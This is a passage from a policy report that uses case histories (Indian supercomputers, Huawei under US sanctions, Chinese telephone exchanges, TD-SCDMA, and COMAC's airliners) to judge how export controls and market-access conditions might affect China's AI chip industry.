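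The processors in the PARAM 8000 came from Inmos, a British company, and later PARAM machines used American ones. India had learned to connect processors and program the resulting machines, but not to make the processors themselves. It still uses foreign chips in its national AI programme.

India's nuclear and defence laboratories also built parallel computers in this period. Washington's refusal to sell a Cray to a science institute therefore did not keep comparable computing power from the people it was worried about. Partial denial worked poorly in India because the parts of a parallel computer were sold openly. Chinese AI chipmakers are in a harder position, since the United States and its allies restrict advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as finished chips.

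### China's supercomputers after 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, alleging that their machines supported work on nuclear weapons. One of them ran Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, which used Intel chips. Its operators had planned to install new Intel chips, which the company could no longer supply.

Sixteen months later, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer with about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors and no American ones. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers, and it held first place until June 2018.

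The American ban did not start the TaihuLight project, although many commentators saw the computer as a consequence of the ban. Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a computer of that size around it, and Chinese engineers had already used an earlier Sunway processor in a supercomputer in 2011. The ban may have strengthened support for the project.

Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the refusal's effects. Its operators replaced its Intel accelerators with a Chinese chip, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine, which kept its older Intel main processors, entered the world ranking in 2018, about three years after the planned date for the Intel upgrade. The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade by a few years and gave a Chinese design a customer it probably would not otherwise have had.

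TaihuLight's memory was slow, however, and it did worse than Tianhe-2 on a second test that requires a computer to move a lot of data. Government laboratories could adapt their programs to work around this, but ordinary customers had little reason to, and the Sunway processor never sold widely. By paying for one very large machine, a state can show that its designers are capable without creating a product that commercial buyers want.

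### Huawei's loss of its suppliers

Huawei was a much larger business than any of these projects and depended far more on foreign suppliers. By 2019 American companies accounted for about a third of its expenses, according to Balbontin. Its subsidiary HiSilicon was a strong chip designer. In late 2018, Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the chips for both.

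The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the rules did not cover most chips that American companies made abroad. Qualcomm could design a phone chip in California, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and sell it to Huawei legally. In May 2020 Washington extended the rules to chips that HiSilicon designed and foreign factories made with American technology. In August 2020 it extended them to any chip that used American technology and was going to Huawei.

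The August rule severely damaged Huawei even though the company had stockpiled chips. Its revenue fell 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year. HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors fell from 16 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 to zero two years later, according to Balbontin.

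China's government helped Huawei cope with the restrictions on its chip imports. In 2020 a group of private and state-backed investors bought Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, for 100 billion yuan. Honor was then free to import foreign chips, and Huawei could save its chip stockpile for more important products.

### Qualcomm's licences

The Commerce Department began to allow some sales again within months. According to Reuters figures cited by CSIS, it approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, and another 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. These values are the maximum sales allowed, and the companies shipped much less.

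Qualcomm received its licence to sell chips to Huawei in November 2020. The company said the licence covered "some 4G products", according to ABS-CBN News' *Qualcomm receives US permission to sell 4G chips to Huawei*. It excluded chips for 5G, the faster mobile standard then spreading through China, so an analyst quoted by NDTV (2020) expected a "limited impact".

Engadget's *Qualcomm gets US permission to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei* notes that before the ban Huawei used its own Kirin processors in expensive phones and Qualcomm's in cheap ones. Afterwards it had to use Qualcomm's 4G chips in its best phones too. Light Reading's *US shuts Qualcomm door after Huawei has bolted* says the US licence for Qualcomm's sales kept Huawei's phone division going. Even so, revenue from the consumer business, which includes phones, fell by 50 per cent in 2021 and another 12 per cent in 2022.

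Estimates conflict on how much Qualcomm sold under the licence. A source told Light Reading that the sales totalled about $1.2 billion. According to DT Next's *Huawei's shift to Kirin processors to hurt Qualcomm the most*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimated that Huawei bought at least 63 million Qualcomm phone chips in 2022 and 2023. Both can be right only if Qualcomm charged less than $20 a chip on average, which is too little for flagship phone processors.

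Qualcomm's own figure is more reliable but covers only the end of the period. The company reported earning about $560 million from product sales to Huawei between late September 2023 and 7 May 2024, when the Commerce Department revoked the licence. By then Huawei already had its own 5G processor.

### Whether the licences slowed Huawei's chip work

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while its Qualcomm licence was still in force. SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on its second-generation 7-nanometre process, N+2. Huawei was not rushing to replace a supply that was about to end. In February that year Qualcomm had said its licence had several years left, according to TechNode's *Qualcomm expects to continue supplying chips to Huawei* (2023), though press reports were already predicting a wider ban.

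CSIS found that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, months before Qualcomm received its licence. The work continued while the licence was in force. Huawei also began to give up Qualcomm's chips before it had to. Before the licence was revoked, Qualcomm told investors that it expected no product revenue from Huawei from October 2024.

There is no sign that the licences stopped Huawei's chip work, but it is harder to know whether they slowed it. SMIC's main problem was learning to run difficult machines reliably, and more money or urgency from Huawei might not have sped that up much. The licences may even have helped, since a phone business that had collapsed completely would have had no use for SMIC's chips in 2023.

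Huawei could easily use Qualcomm's chips without coming to depend on them, for three reasons. The licence left out 5G, so Huawei's own designers could still aim for the most valuable part of the market. Huawei designed chips for its own phones, so it never had to persuade another company to accept a weaker one. And phone software moves fairly easily between Qualcomm's processors and HiSilicon's, because both follow designs from the British company Arm.

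None of this is true of Nvidia's H200. It is much stronger than Huawei's chip, the buyers are separate companies such as ByteDance, and their code is written for CUDA. The H20 is more like the 4G chips, because Chinese designers already had products that could rival it.

Huawei's laptops may be a better guide to what happens with CUDA, because laptop users need programs that run on their operating system, as AI developers need code that runs on their chips. Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019. Microsoft had a licence to supply Windows for Huawei's laptops until March 2025. Huawei moved its new laptops to HarmonyOS only after that licence expired, according to reports that Balbontin cites. Access to Windows does seem to have delayed the switch by several years, although Huawei may have needed some of that time to get HarmonyOS ready for laptops.

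### Rival explanations for Huawei's recovery

Balbontin argues that the sanctions made Huawei more innovative. Huawei says it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. Research workers made up an average of 45 per cent of its staff in 2014–2018 and 55 per cent in 2020–2024. Huawei spent an average of 20 per cent of its revenue on research between 2019 and 2023, more than any competitor except Intel.

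Huawei's research spending as a share of revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, because its revenue fell by 28.5 per cent in 2021. A research budget equal to 16 per cent of revenue before the fall would have reached 22 per cent without growing. Balbontin also reports that the growth of Huawei's research budget slowed after the restrictions.

Huawei did much of its preparation before Washington put it on the Entity List. It more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020, after a committee of the US House of Representatives published a critical report on it in October 2012. Its stock of raw materials rose by 86 per cent in 2018. When Washington announced the Entity List decision, HiSilicon's chief executive told staff that they had been building a "spare tire" for such a day. Huawei seems to have been responding to the threat of sanctions as much as to the sanctions themselves.

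CSIS attributes the Mate 60 Pro mainly to gaps in the export controls. The December 2020 restrictions on SMIC blocked only tools that were "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Few tools are, because chipmakers can reuse more than 90 per cent of their equipment when they move from 14 to 7 nanometres. American officials therefore approved many of the licence applications. Japan did not restrict its toolmakers until July 2023, and the Netherlands did not do so until September. China's imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023.

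According to CSIS, Huawei probably designed the chip with pirated American software, because its own design tools had reached only 14 nanometres that spring. Industry sources told the think tank that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs. One source called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", but others said that nobody was diverting complete machines.

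The CSIS account better explains how SMIC was able to make the chip, while Balbontin's evidence helps explain why Huawei had a design ready and was willing to pay for it. Balbontin concludes that there should be no controls without allied support, whereas CSIS thinks that earlier allied controls could have worked. The phone doesn't show which view is right, because the allied controls had only just begun in 2023.

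Partial sanctions may also affect which companies help replace American technology. Fuller (2021), a specialist in China's chip industry, argued that chipmakers outside Huawei would cooperate with Chinese toolmakers only if Washington threatened them too. He expected that cooperation to shrink if the Biden administration kept the sanctions narrow or loosened them.

Fuller's own later figures, which CSIS cites, do not fit that forecast well. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022, almost entirely before the broad American controls of October 2022. Most of the sales were for older types of chip. Fear of a future cut-off seems to have been enough to turn some companies away from American suppliers. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time on removing them by May 2021, about a year and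 a half before Washington put it on the Entity List. H200 licences that Washington can revoke would leave that fear in place.

### Huawei's phone chips since the licences ended

The revocation of May 2024 had no visible effect on how many processors Huawei made. HiSilicon's share of phone processors worldwide was 3 per cent that spring, 4 per cent a year later and 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global smartphone APSoC market share quarterly*. The latest rise occurred because the market shrank. Worldwide phone shipments fell by 21 per cent over the year, and HiSilicon's shipments also fell.

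Limited manufacturing capacity explains this better than a lack of orders. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC could process about 35,000 advanced wafers a month, a third of them at 7 nanometres, and that about half of the chips worked. At 550 phone chips per wafer, that is roughly 38 million working chips a year, while Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024. The shortfall probably explains why Huawei was still buying from Qualcomm after the Mate 60 Pro. At the 76 per cent yield of TSMC's early 7-nanometre production, SMIC would have made about 58 million working chips from the same wafers.

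Huawei's chips have improved since 2023, but from a lower starting point than in 2020. The earlier Kirin 9000 was made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, while the Kirin 9000s of 2023 was made on SMIC's 7-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process*. TrendForce judged the 2023 chip to be two to three years behind the best from Qualcomm and MediaTek. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that the new Kirin 9030 was close to a true 5-nanometre chip. After five years, Huawei had almost recovered the manufacturing level it lost when TSMC stopped supplying it. SMIC's process still trails Intel's newest by 38 per cent in transistor density, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*.

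Huawei's phones have still sold well in China. The company led the Chinese phone market in the first quarter of 2026 with 20 per cent of shipments, partly because some rivals had raised their prices, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei tops China smartphone market as memory costs squeeze rivals* (2026). Its shipments in China rose by 13 per cent between January and August, while the market shrank by 7 per cent.

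Huawei's phones now compete with its AI chips for factory capacity. Two days before the launch of the Mate 90 on 1 October 2026, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that the company's Ascend chips also draw on it, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). The new phone's processor stacks its wiring in three dimensions to gain speed, which uses more wafers. Phones that would once have used Qualcomm chips now take up some of SMIC's scarce capacity, so the end of the licences may have left Huawei with fewer AI chips than it could otherwise have made.

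## Case histories of telephone networks and mobile phones

In the early 1980s, no Chinese company could design or make a digital telephone exchange, which is in effect a large computer that connects callers. Huawei started out in the late 1980s by selling exchanges from a Hong Kong company, and by 2001 it was selling its own equipment in more than thirty countries. In the meantime, Beijing let foreign makers sell exchanges if they set up factories with Chinese partners, and later steered orders towards purely Chinese companies.

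### Western controls on digital exchanges

In the 1980s Western governments restricted sales of digital exchanges to communist countries through CoCom, a committee of most NATO members, Japan and, later, Australia. Every member had to approve each sale. A State Department official said in 1985 that there were "more China cases than all others put together", according to *High-Tech Exports to China Still Being Delayed, Despite Eased Rules*.

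By the end of the decade the technology had spread too far for the controls to work well. *Digital SPC Switching Technology* (Fischman and Jorstad 1990), a study for the Pentagon, concluded that controlling the technology might not be feasible. Twelve companies supplied almost all of the world's digital exchanges, and one of the largest, Ericsson, was based in Sweden, which did not belong to CoCom. To win orders abroad, a seller often had to build a local factory and almost always had to transfer its latest technology. The study's list of such factories already included one in Shanghai.

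CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, and within days Washington allowed American companies to sell nearly all telecoms equipment to civilian buyers in China without individual licences. The companies had complained that the controls forced them to sell outdated equipment, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The new rule did not let them export the technology for developing and making the equipment, according to *Export Controls* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Washington made a similar distinction in 2026, when it licensed H200s but kept its restrictions on chipmaking tools.

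### What Shanghai Bell had to agree to

Shanghai Bell, the first joint venture to make telephone equipment in China, was founded in 1983 and began production in 1985. The foreign partner was the Belgian company Bell Telephone Manufacturing, which later became part of the French group Alcatel. The Chinese partner was the industrial arm of the posts and telecommunications ministry. The ministry also ran the telephone network, so it was the venture's regulator, main customer and part-owner.

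Smith-Gillespie (2001), in *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry*, reports that Chinese-made parts had to make up about 20 per cent of Shanghai Bell's components, by cost, in the first few years and 70 per cent by 1993. Officials checked progress regularly and linked it to the renewal of the company's licences to import other components. In return, the ministry guaranteed the company a large customer by making its exchange, the System 12, one of the main systems for the national network.

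The deal also brought chip production to China. The Belgian company supplied the technology for a second venture, Shanghai Belling, to make integrated circuits for the System 12. Northern Telecom of Canada accepted similar terms in the early 1990s. Tech Monitor reported that the company agreed to open an exchange factory, a research branch, and a joint venture to design and make chips.

By 1998 Shanghai Bell had made exchange equipment for 33 million telephone lines, about a quarter of the total sold in China. Its local content had reached 74 per cent, but the official formula counted parts from foreign-owned factories in China as local. Chinese officials were less satisfied with the transfer of technology, complaining that foreign partners shared it slowly and kept the most valuable technology to themselves.

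### The Chinese exchanges

In 1988 a military research institute joined an exchange factory in Luoyang and the ministry's industrial arm to develop a Chinese digital exchange, the HJD-04. The military team started the project, according to Shen (1999). The partners had a working exchange by the end of 1991, and the ministry approved it for the public network in September 1993. *Flying dragon heralds auspicious climate* (Wang and Sun, 1995) reports that the state set aside 500 million yuan to improve production of the HJD-04. In 1995 the government combined nine factories that made the exchange into one company, Great Dragon. Three other Chinese companies, Huawei, ZTE and Datang, won approval for their own large exchanges that year.

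The table gives each maker's share of the lines shipped in China, calculated from market research figures in Smith-Gillespie's thesis. The shares do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Maker | 1996 (per cent) | 1998 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Alcatel, including Shanghai Bell | 35 | 22 |
| Siemens | 14 | 15 |
| Five other foreign brands | 28 | 21 |
| Huawei | 8 | 18 |
| Great Dragon | 8 | 13 |
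| ZTE | 2 | 8 |
| Datang | 4 | 3 |
| Others | 2 | 1 |

The four Chinese companies' combined share rose from 21 to 41 per cent in two years. The market grew only from 23.5 million to 24 million lines, so most of their gain was business that foreign brands lost. By then nearly all the foreign brands' exchanges were also made in China. The information ministry reported that 99 per cent of the exchanges added in 1999 were locally made.

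Great Dragon's success is often overstated. Smith-Gillespie cites a claim that it had sold 17 million lines by 1998 and held 17 per cent of the country's installed exchanges. According to the market research figures, it had 8.2 million lines, or 6 per cent. The two figures in the larger claim are also inconsistent with each other, since 17 million lines would have been about 13 per cent of the network.

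### Why the Chinese companies gained

China ended reduced duties and taxes on imported telephone exchanges in 1995, a year after planners generally stopped approving imports paid for with foreign loans. These changes gave foreign makers a reason to produce in China, but they do little to explain why Huawei then won orders away from foreign brands that were already producing there.

Procurement preference is a better explanation. In 1996 the ministry brought the Chinese makers together with more than 30 provincial telephone authorities, which went on to order over 7 million lines. A second meeting in 1997 produced agreements for 17 million lines over two years. The four companies shipped a total of about 15.5 million lines in 1997 and 1998, so orders from these meetings could account for nearly all their sales. But nobody knows how many of those lines the authorities would have bought anyway.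 Officials told the authorities to prefer domestic products only when price and quality were similar. Richer provinces had considerable freedom to choose, while poorer ones relied on the ministry for money and had to accept its decisions.

Price was a strong reason to buy Chinese exchanges. The price of an exchange fell from about $110–115 a line in 1995 to $40–60 in 1998, partly because so many factories were making the HJD-04 and its rivals. Siemens cut its prices by about two thirds between 1992 and 1998 and roughly kept its market share, while Alcatel lost more than a third of its share.

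Huawei also began where foreign companies were not competing. It sold its first exchange, which had only 2,000 lines, to a small city in Zhejiang province that the multinationals had neglected, according to Liu (2005) in *China's Development Model*. A 10,000-line version followed in September 1993 and sold well in rural areas. ZTE's predecessor won 13 per cent of the rural market that year. Both companies therefore had customers before the ministry's first purchasing meeting, so the meetings helped products that already worked. Huawei gave some buyers another reason to choose it by setting up seven product development ventures with provincial and city telecoms bureaux, China Economic Review reported.

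State banks lent heavily to the Chinese makers' customers, but the loans came late. In 1998 Datang obtained nearly $1 billion in credit, more than 85 per cent of it meant for financing customers' purchases. Its shipments had fallen by a quarter between 1996 and 1998. The credit may have helped Datang afterwards, but Huawei's and ZTE's early growth in the countryside must have had other causes.

The effect of training in the joint ventures is the hardest to measure. Shanghai Bell led to the creation of more than 80 electronics companies, and by the 1990s engineers could leave a joint venture for a private company much more easily than before. *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* (Mu and Lee, 2005) treats the spread of knowledge as central to the catch-up, and Tan (2003) credits foreign investment and technology transfer alongside state programmes. Smith-Gillespie,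 who interviewed managers and engineers at Huawei and ZTE, gives more weight to the companies' own research, though the interviewees had a reason to stress it. The HJD-04 project began three years after Shanghai Bell started production, which is consistent with learning from the joint venture but does not prove it.

The end of Western controls seems to have had different effects in different parts of the industry. Chinese companies already had working exchanges when the United States freed sales in 1994, and their share of that market later rose. They were much weaker in the optical equipment that carries calls between cities. The CoCom countries had tightly controlled the most advanced type before 1994, and afterwards foreign companies sold large quantities of it and set up joint ventures to make it in China. In 1999 foreign makers still had more than 90 per cent of the market for the national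 network and 70 per cent in the provinces. The H20, which Chinese chips could rival, is like the exchanges, and the H200 is like the optical equipment. However, optical equipment was also harder to make, and five years of foreign dominance did not prevent Huawei from later becoming one of the world's largest sellers of it.

### Handset licences and bought-in designs

Chinese companies were late to enter mobile networks. In 1999, they had 2 per cent of base station revenue and 4 per cent of mobile switch revenue, while Ericsson, Nokia and Motorola dominated. The government had stopped approving new joint ventures for equipment using GSM, the main mobile standard, in November 1998. It also pressed existing ventures to use more Chinese parts, and American officials expected it to ask these ventures to export more. The government applied most of this pressure through project approvals and put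 little of it in published law.

From 1999, companies also needed a government licence to make mobile phones. Chinese brands' share of phone sales rose from 5.3 per cent that year to 54.7 per cent in 2003, according to Liu. The licences kept some competitors out, but the Chinese brands produced little of the technology in their phones. Ningbo Bird, the largest, used designs from the Korean company Sewon and learned the design process by working with Sagem of France. Chinese phone makers spent about $1 billion on Korean technology in 2002.

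Companies without licences also did well. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek sold a package of chips, software and a reference design that made phones simple to produce (Marukawa 2010, *Chinese Innovations in Mobile Telecommunications*). An estimated 55 per cent of the phones that Chinese brands made in 2005 used MediaTek's chips. Hundreds of small, unlicensed manufacturers in Shenzhen bought the same package. In 2008 these and similar firms sold about 70 million phones in China, in a market that one estimate put at 270 million. The government dropped the licences in 2007, and by early 2009 a formerly unlicensed maker, Tianyu, was the best-selling Chinese brand.

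The licensing rule probably helped Chinese brands win sales, but it did not select for the strongest manufacturers, and foreign suppliers still provided the key components.

### Qualcomm and the price of entry

Chinese officials believed that domestic manufacturers had missed their chance in GSM, and wanted them to be ready for CDMA, a rival technology. The American company Qualcomm held most of the important CDMA patents. The government delayed letting the operator China Unicom open a CDMA network while companies such as ZTE developed the equipment. Qualcomm licensed its patents to a group of Chinese manufacturers in 2001, shortly before the network opened.

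Foreign phone makers also needed a local partner. The ministry issued 19 licences to make CDMA phones and said it would grant no more. RCR Wireless reported that Motorola was the only foreign company to get one, so the others had to work with Chinese licence holders. Hitachi wanted to work with Hisense, and Nokia chose Beijing-based Capitel. Samsung set up a joint venture to make CDMA network equipment, in which Shanghai Bell held 51 per cent (CERNET, 2001).

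Qualcomm's patent licences resembled those that IBM gave Japanese computer makers in 1960. They allowed Chinese companies to make CDMA products but did not give them the knowledge to design the chips, which Qualcomm continued to sell. China also used its market as leverage over patent royalties. In 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission fined Qualcomm about $975 million for abusing its market power, and the company agreed to charge lower royalties on phones sold in China.

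ZTE became one of the largest sellers of CDMA networks in the world. Beijing's delay may have helped by giving ZTE time to finish its first complete system in June 2000. But ZTE was also gaining quickly in ordinary exchanges, where Beijing had imposed no delay.

### TD-SCDMA

The government went further with third-generation (3G) mobile networks, backing a Chinese standard called TD-SCDMA. The technology began with a company that two Chinese engineers founded in Texas in 1995 and its joint venture with a Chinese state research academy. The venture's main early product was a cheap wireless link for rural telephones. The academy later moved the research staff to a new state company, Datang, to develop the 3G version, with help from Siemens until 2004. In 1999 the International Telecommunication Union accepted TD-SCDMA as one of five global 3G standards.

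Beijing then protected the standard in several ways. It reserved 155 megahertz of radio spectrum for TD-SCDMA's type of system and left 180 megahertz for the two rival standards to share. It gave a group of Chinese manufacturers 700 million yuan, which they passed to Datang as patent fees. And it withheld 3G licences from every operator until TD-SCDMA was ready. China Mobile began a commercial trial in 2008 and a full service in January 2009, eight years after Japan launched the first 3G network. The other operators had to wait until later that year.

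The government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, which did not want it. In 2006 China Mobile's chief executive had told bankers that the company would probably combine the standard with other technologies, according to *China Mobile cool on 3G standard* (2006). China Unicom and China Telecom got the two international standards, according to GSMA Intelligence's *China Mobile to remain dominant as China begins 3G rollout*.

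A consultancy linked to the information ministry had forecast 34 million TD-SCDMA subscribers in 2010. That April there were 8 million, some of whom had only a wireless home telephone that China Mobile gave away with prepaid calls. One reason for the low number was the choice of phones. China Mobile offered 28 models, compared with 94 from China Unicom, which could draw on phones that manufacturers were already making for other countries.

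Protection did not keep the suppliers financially sound either. They had worked for years without income because the government delayed 3G service to give them time. In 2008 Commit, one of the main companies making TD-SCDMA phone chips, collapsed, and Datang put its 32 per cent stake in another, T3G, up for sale (China Daily, *Datang set to sell off T3G stake*, 2008). Datang had also turned to a foreign partner for the phones' core technology, agreeing in 2001 to develop chips and software with the Dutch company Philips (Gregson, *TD-SCDMA joint venture in the works*, 2001).

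Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the cost of the 3G network at more than 188 billion yuan by the end of 2014, or about 200 billion yuan ($32 billion) with marketing and phones. By then China Mobile had decided to phase the network out and move customers to 4G, according to RCR Wireless' *RIP*. The 200 billion yuan total does not subtract the network's revenue or what China Mobile would have had to spend on another 3G network instead. The cost of the policy is the extra spending and lost customers compared with that alternative, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

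The policy also had benefits. China Mobile's 4G network used TD-LTE, a newer standard that handles radio traffic in a similar way and that operators in other countries also adopted, so Chinese engineers could use some of what they had learned. Marukawa points out that by holding back 3G, the government also accidentally gave the unlicensed phone makers several more years to sell older phones and improve them.

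### What carries over to AI chips

Chinese telecoms companies caught up largely by combining parts they could buy. For its first internet router in the mid-1990s, Huawei took apart a foreign competitor's machine, wrote its own software and bought the main chips from Motorola, which also supplied design tools and an engineer. Texas Instruments set up a joint laboratory with Huawei in 1997. In 2000 IBM beat Intel and other suppliers to a contract for the chips in Huawei's newer equipment. Foreign suppliers were competing for Huawei's business, and their governments did not stop them.

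AI chips are the kind of part that Huawei used to buy. Their Chinese designers need advanced factories and HBM, which the United States and its allies restrict. The factory that Beijing obtained for Shanghai Belling did not solve this problem, since Huawei still relied on TSMC for its best phone processors when American rules cut it off in 2020. Chinese companies are better placed to repeat their telecoms success in servers and data centres than in chips, because they could build those systems from many weaker domestic chips.

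Customers could also mix telephone exchanges from different suppliers more easily than they can mix AI chips. The HJD-04 had to use the same signalling system as every other exchange in the national network, so a provincial authority could install a Huawei exchange in one town and keep its Shanghai Bell exchanges elsewhere. A firm that adds Huawei's AI chips to a data centre full of Nvidia's must maintain code for both CANN and CUDA. TD-SCDMA is a closer parallel to AI chips because it needed its own phones, chips and base stations. These all arrived late, so customers were slow to switch.

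Huawei found its early customers in small towns that foreign companies had ignored. Nvidia does not ignore any large group of Chinese buyers, so Beijing has had to create a protected market, for instance by telling state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Those centres may be as useful to Huawei as the small towns were if they run demanding work and report faults, but they will be less useful if they install the chips to satisfy officials and leave them idle.

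The government also controlled the buyers more closely in telecoms than it does in AI chips. State-owned China Mobile had to build a network it did not want, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance are private and can design their own chips. They can also rent computing power abroad, at least until the American restrictions of November 2026 take full effect.

Competition among Chinese suppliers may be the hardest feature to reproduce in AI chips. Four companies competed to sell telephone exchanges, each could obtain chips abroad, and the price per line fell by about half in three years. Most Chinese AI chip designers depend on SMIC, so while its capacity is short, an extra order for one designer's chips mostly means fewer chips for another.

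## Case histories of airliners and jet engines

A Shanghai factory began assembling American airliners in the mid-1980s, when Shanghai Bell was starting to make telephone exchanges in the same city. Chinese companies had won a large share of the exchange market by 1998, but China's own large airliner, the C919, did not carry paying passengers until 2023 and still flies on imported engines. For most of that time Chinese airlines could buy Boeing and Airbus jets, and Beijing asked for factories, parts contracts and joint ventures in return. This makes aviation the longest test of access conditions in an industry where the foreign product stayed on sale.

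### McDonnell Douglas in Shanghai

China first tried to build a large jet without a foreign partner. The Y-10, which resembled Boeing's 707, flew in 1980 but could not compete with the airliners then on sale, and China stopped the programme after two aircraft. In 1985 the American company McDonnell Douglas formed a joint venture to assemble its MD-80 series jets in Shanghai for Chinese airlines. The factory built 35 of them, according to *China's Growing Market for Large Civil Aircraft* (Andersen, 2008), a US International Trade Commission staff paper.

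McDonnell Douglas won a larger order, called Trunkliner, in 1992. Norris reported in the trade press that the original deal was for 40 aircraft, all to be built in China. According to FlightGlobal, Beijing had once considered 150, but the programme shrank because Chinese agencies disagreed. The state aviation trading company wanted the technology, while the airline regulator thought the deal would commit China's carriers to too many aircraft that were not their first choice. In 1994 the two sides moved half of the production to California, and China paid a $400 million premium for the change on a $1.6 billion order.

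Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and ended production of the MD-90, which Shanghai was building. The Chinese government asked to cancel Trunkliner in August 1998. Shanghai completed only two aircraft, according to Jeziorski in Flight International, though Andersen counts three. The government had allocated them to Shenzhen Airlines, which no longer wanted them. More than 6,000 production workers and 1,000 designers risked losing their jobs.

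The Shanghai factory had learned to assemble one seller's aircraft, so it had nothing to build when the seller dropped the model. Some of that experience carried over to the ARJ21, a regional jet that China began designing in 2002 and based on the MD-90.

### Aircraft orders in return for factories

Airbus and Boeing competed for the Chinese market, which gave Beijing more bargaining power than it had with a single seller. Contracts rarely mention trading orders for local work, but RAND's *Ready for Takeoff*, a study of Chinese aerospace with data up to 2010, found a clear correlation between orders and local work. In 2005 Chinese airlines agreed to buy up to 60 of Boeing's 787s. Later that year Boeing chose several Chinese suppliers for the 787, some as the only source of a large component.

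Airbus went further and agreed to build its first final assembly line outside Europe, in Tianjin, after winning an order for 150 A320s in 2005. China ordered another 150 A320s and 20 of the larger A350s in 2006. The line opened in September 2008 and had delivered 25 jets by August 2010. Each jet cost more to produce there than in Europe, and the line served only Chinese customers, so RAND concluded that Airbus had built it to win sales. Airbus's share of China's fleet rose from 7 per cent in 1995 to 43 per cent in 2010.

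RAND also lists other possible reasons for Airbus's gains, including Boeing's weaker customer relations and, according to Boeing, Airbus's discounts. Later figures also have more than one possible explanation. ITIF's *COMAC* (2026) counts about 760 Airbus deliveries to China between 2019 and early 2026, against about 190 from Boeing, but Boeing was also dealing with the aftermath of two fatal 737 MAX crashes. Airbus opened a second Chinese line in October 2025, and in December it delivered its 800th A320-family jet from China.

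Chinese engineers learned relatively little from final assembly, because Airbus shipped the major parts from Hamburg when the Tianjin line opened. They learned more from making parts. The clearest case of a skill passing from a foreign programme to a Chinese aircraft is wing-making. Xi'an Aircraft makes wings for the Tianjin A320s and also won the work on the C919's wing.

Foreign companies that met Beijing's conditions did not always get the sales they expected. Brazil's Embraer formed a joint venture in Harbin in 2003 to build 50-seat jets. Its factory could make 24 a year but had delivered only 36 by August 2010, and had closed by 2016. RAND suggests that Chinese airlines held back because they expected to have to order the ARJ21. Embraer's jet competed with one that Chinese engineers were about to finish, whereas Airbus was selling an aircraft that no Chinese company could make. Beijing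 later made a similar distinction when it admitted some H200s but discouraged purchases of the H20.

### Joint ventures for the C919

In May 2008 the government created COMAC, a state-owned company, to build commercial aircraft. The following January COMAC announced the C919, a competitor to the A320 and the Boeing 737. It told foreign bidders that it expected them to form joint ventures with Chinese partners, especially in advanced materials and flight controls, where Chinese technology was behind. Wu Guanghui, a COMAC deputy general manager, described local production as a requirement for foreign suppliers.

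Foreign companies complied. GE and the state aerospace group AVIC planned a 50:50 venture for the C919's avionics, its flight and navigation electronics. The American company Eaton took 49 per cent of a venture with a COMAC subsidiary for fuel and hydraulic pipes. Eaton valued this work at $1.8 billion, assuming sales of 2,500 aircraft. AIN's *Study* (2014), a news report on later RAND research, counted 13 American and European companies with joint ventures for the C919 and noted that some suppliers doubted COMAC would build the jet in significant numbers. A supplier with such doubts had little reason to give its venture more than was required.

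The joint ventures did not make the C919 a mainly Chinese aircraft. CSIS's *China's COMAC* (2020) counted 82 main suppliers, of which only 14 were Chinese, and half of those were joint ventures with foreign companies. RAND had found a decade earlier that COMAC was giving every foreign contract to a joint venture. Both findings could be true if many ventures only assembled or supported equipment that the foreign parent still made abroad. ITIF found that most of the engines, avionics and hydraulics still came from Western factories, and cited an estimate that foreign suppliers provided 91 per cent of the aircraft's critical systems, by value and complexity.

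A C919 supplier could satisfy COMAC by opening a factory in China with a Chinese partner, even if it kept the valuable work in its home country. Shanghai Bell faced a stricter condition, because its import licences depended on meeting local content targets.

### Late deliveries and reluctant airlines

COMAC has missed most of its targets. The table compares its plans with the results, using figures from RAND, ITIF, CSIS and later reports.

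| Milestone | COMAC's target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First ARJ21 delivery | Late 2011 | 2015 |
| First C919 flight | 2014 | May 2017 |
| First C919 delivery | 2016 | December 2022 |
| European approval of the C919 | 2026 | Not before 2028 |
| C919 production | Eventually 150 a year | 43 delivered in total by September 2026 |

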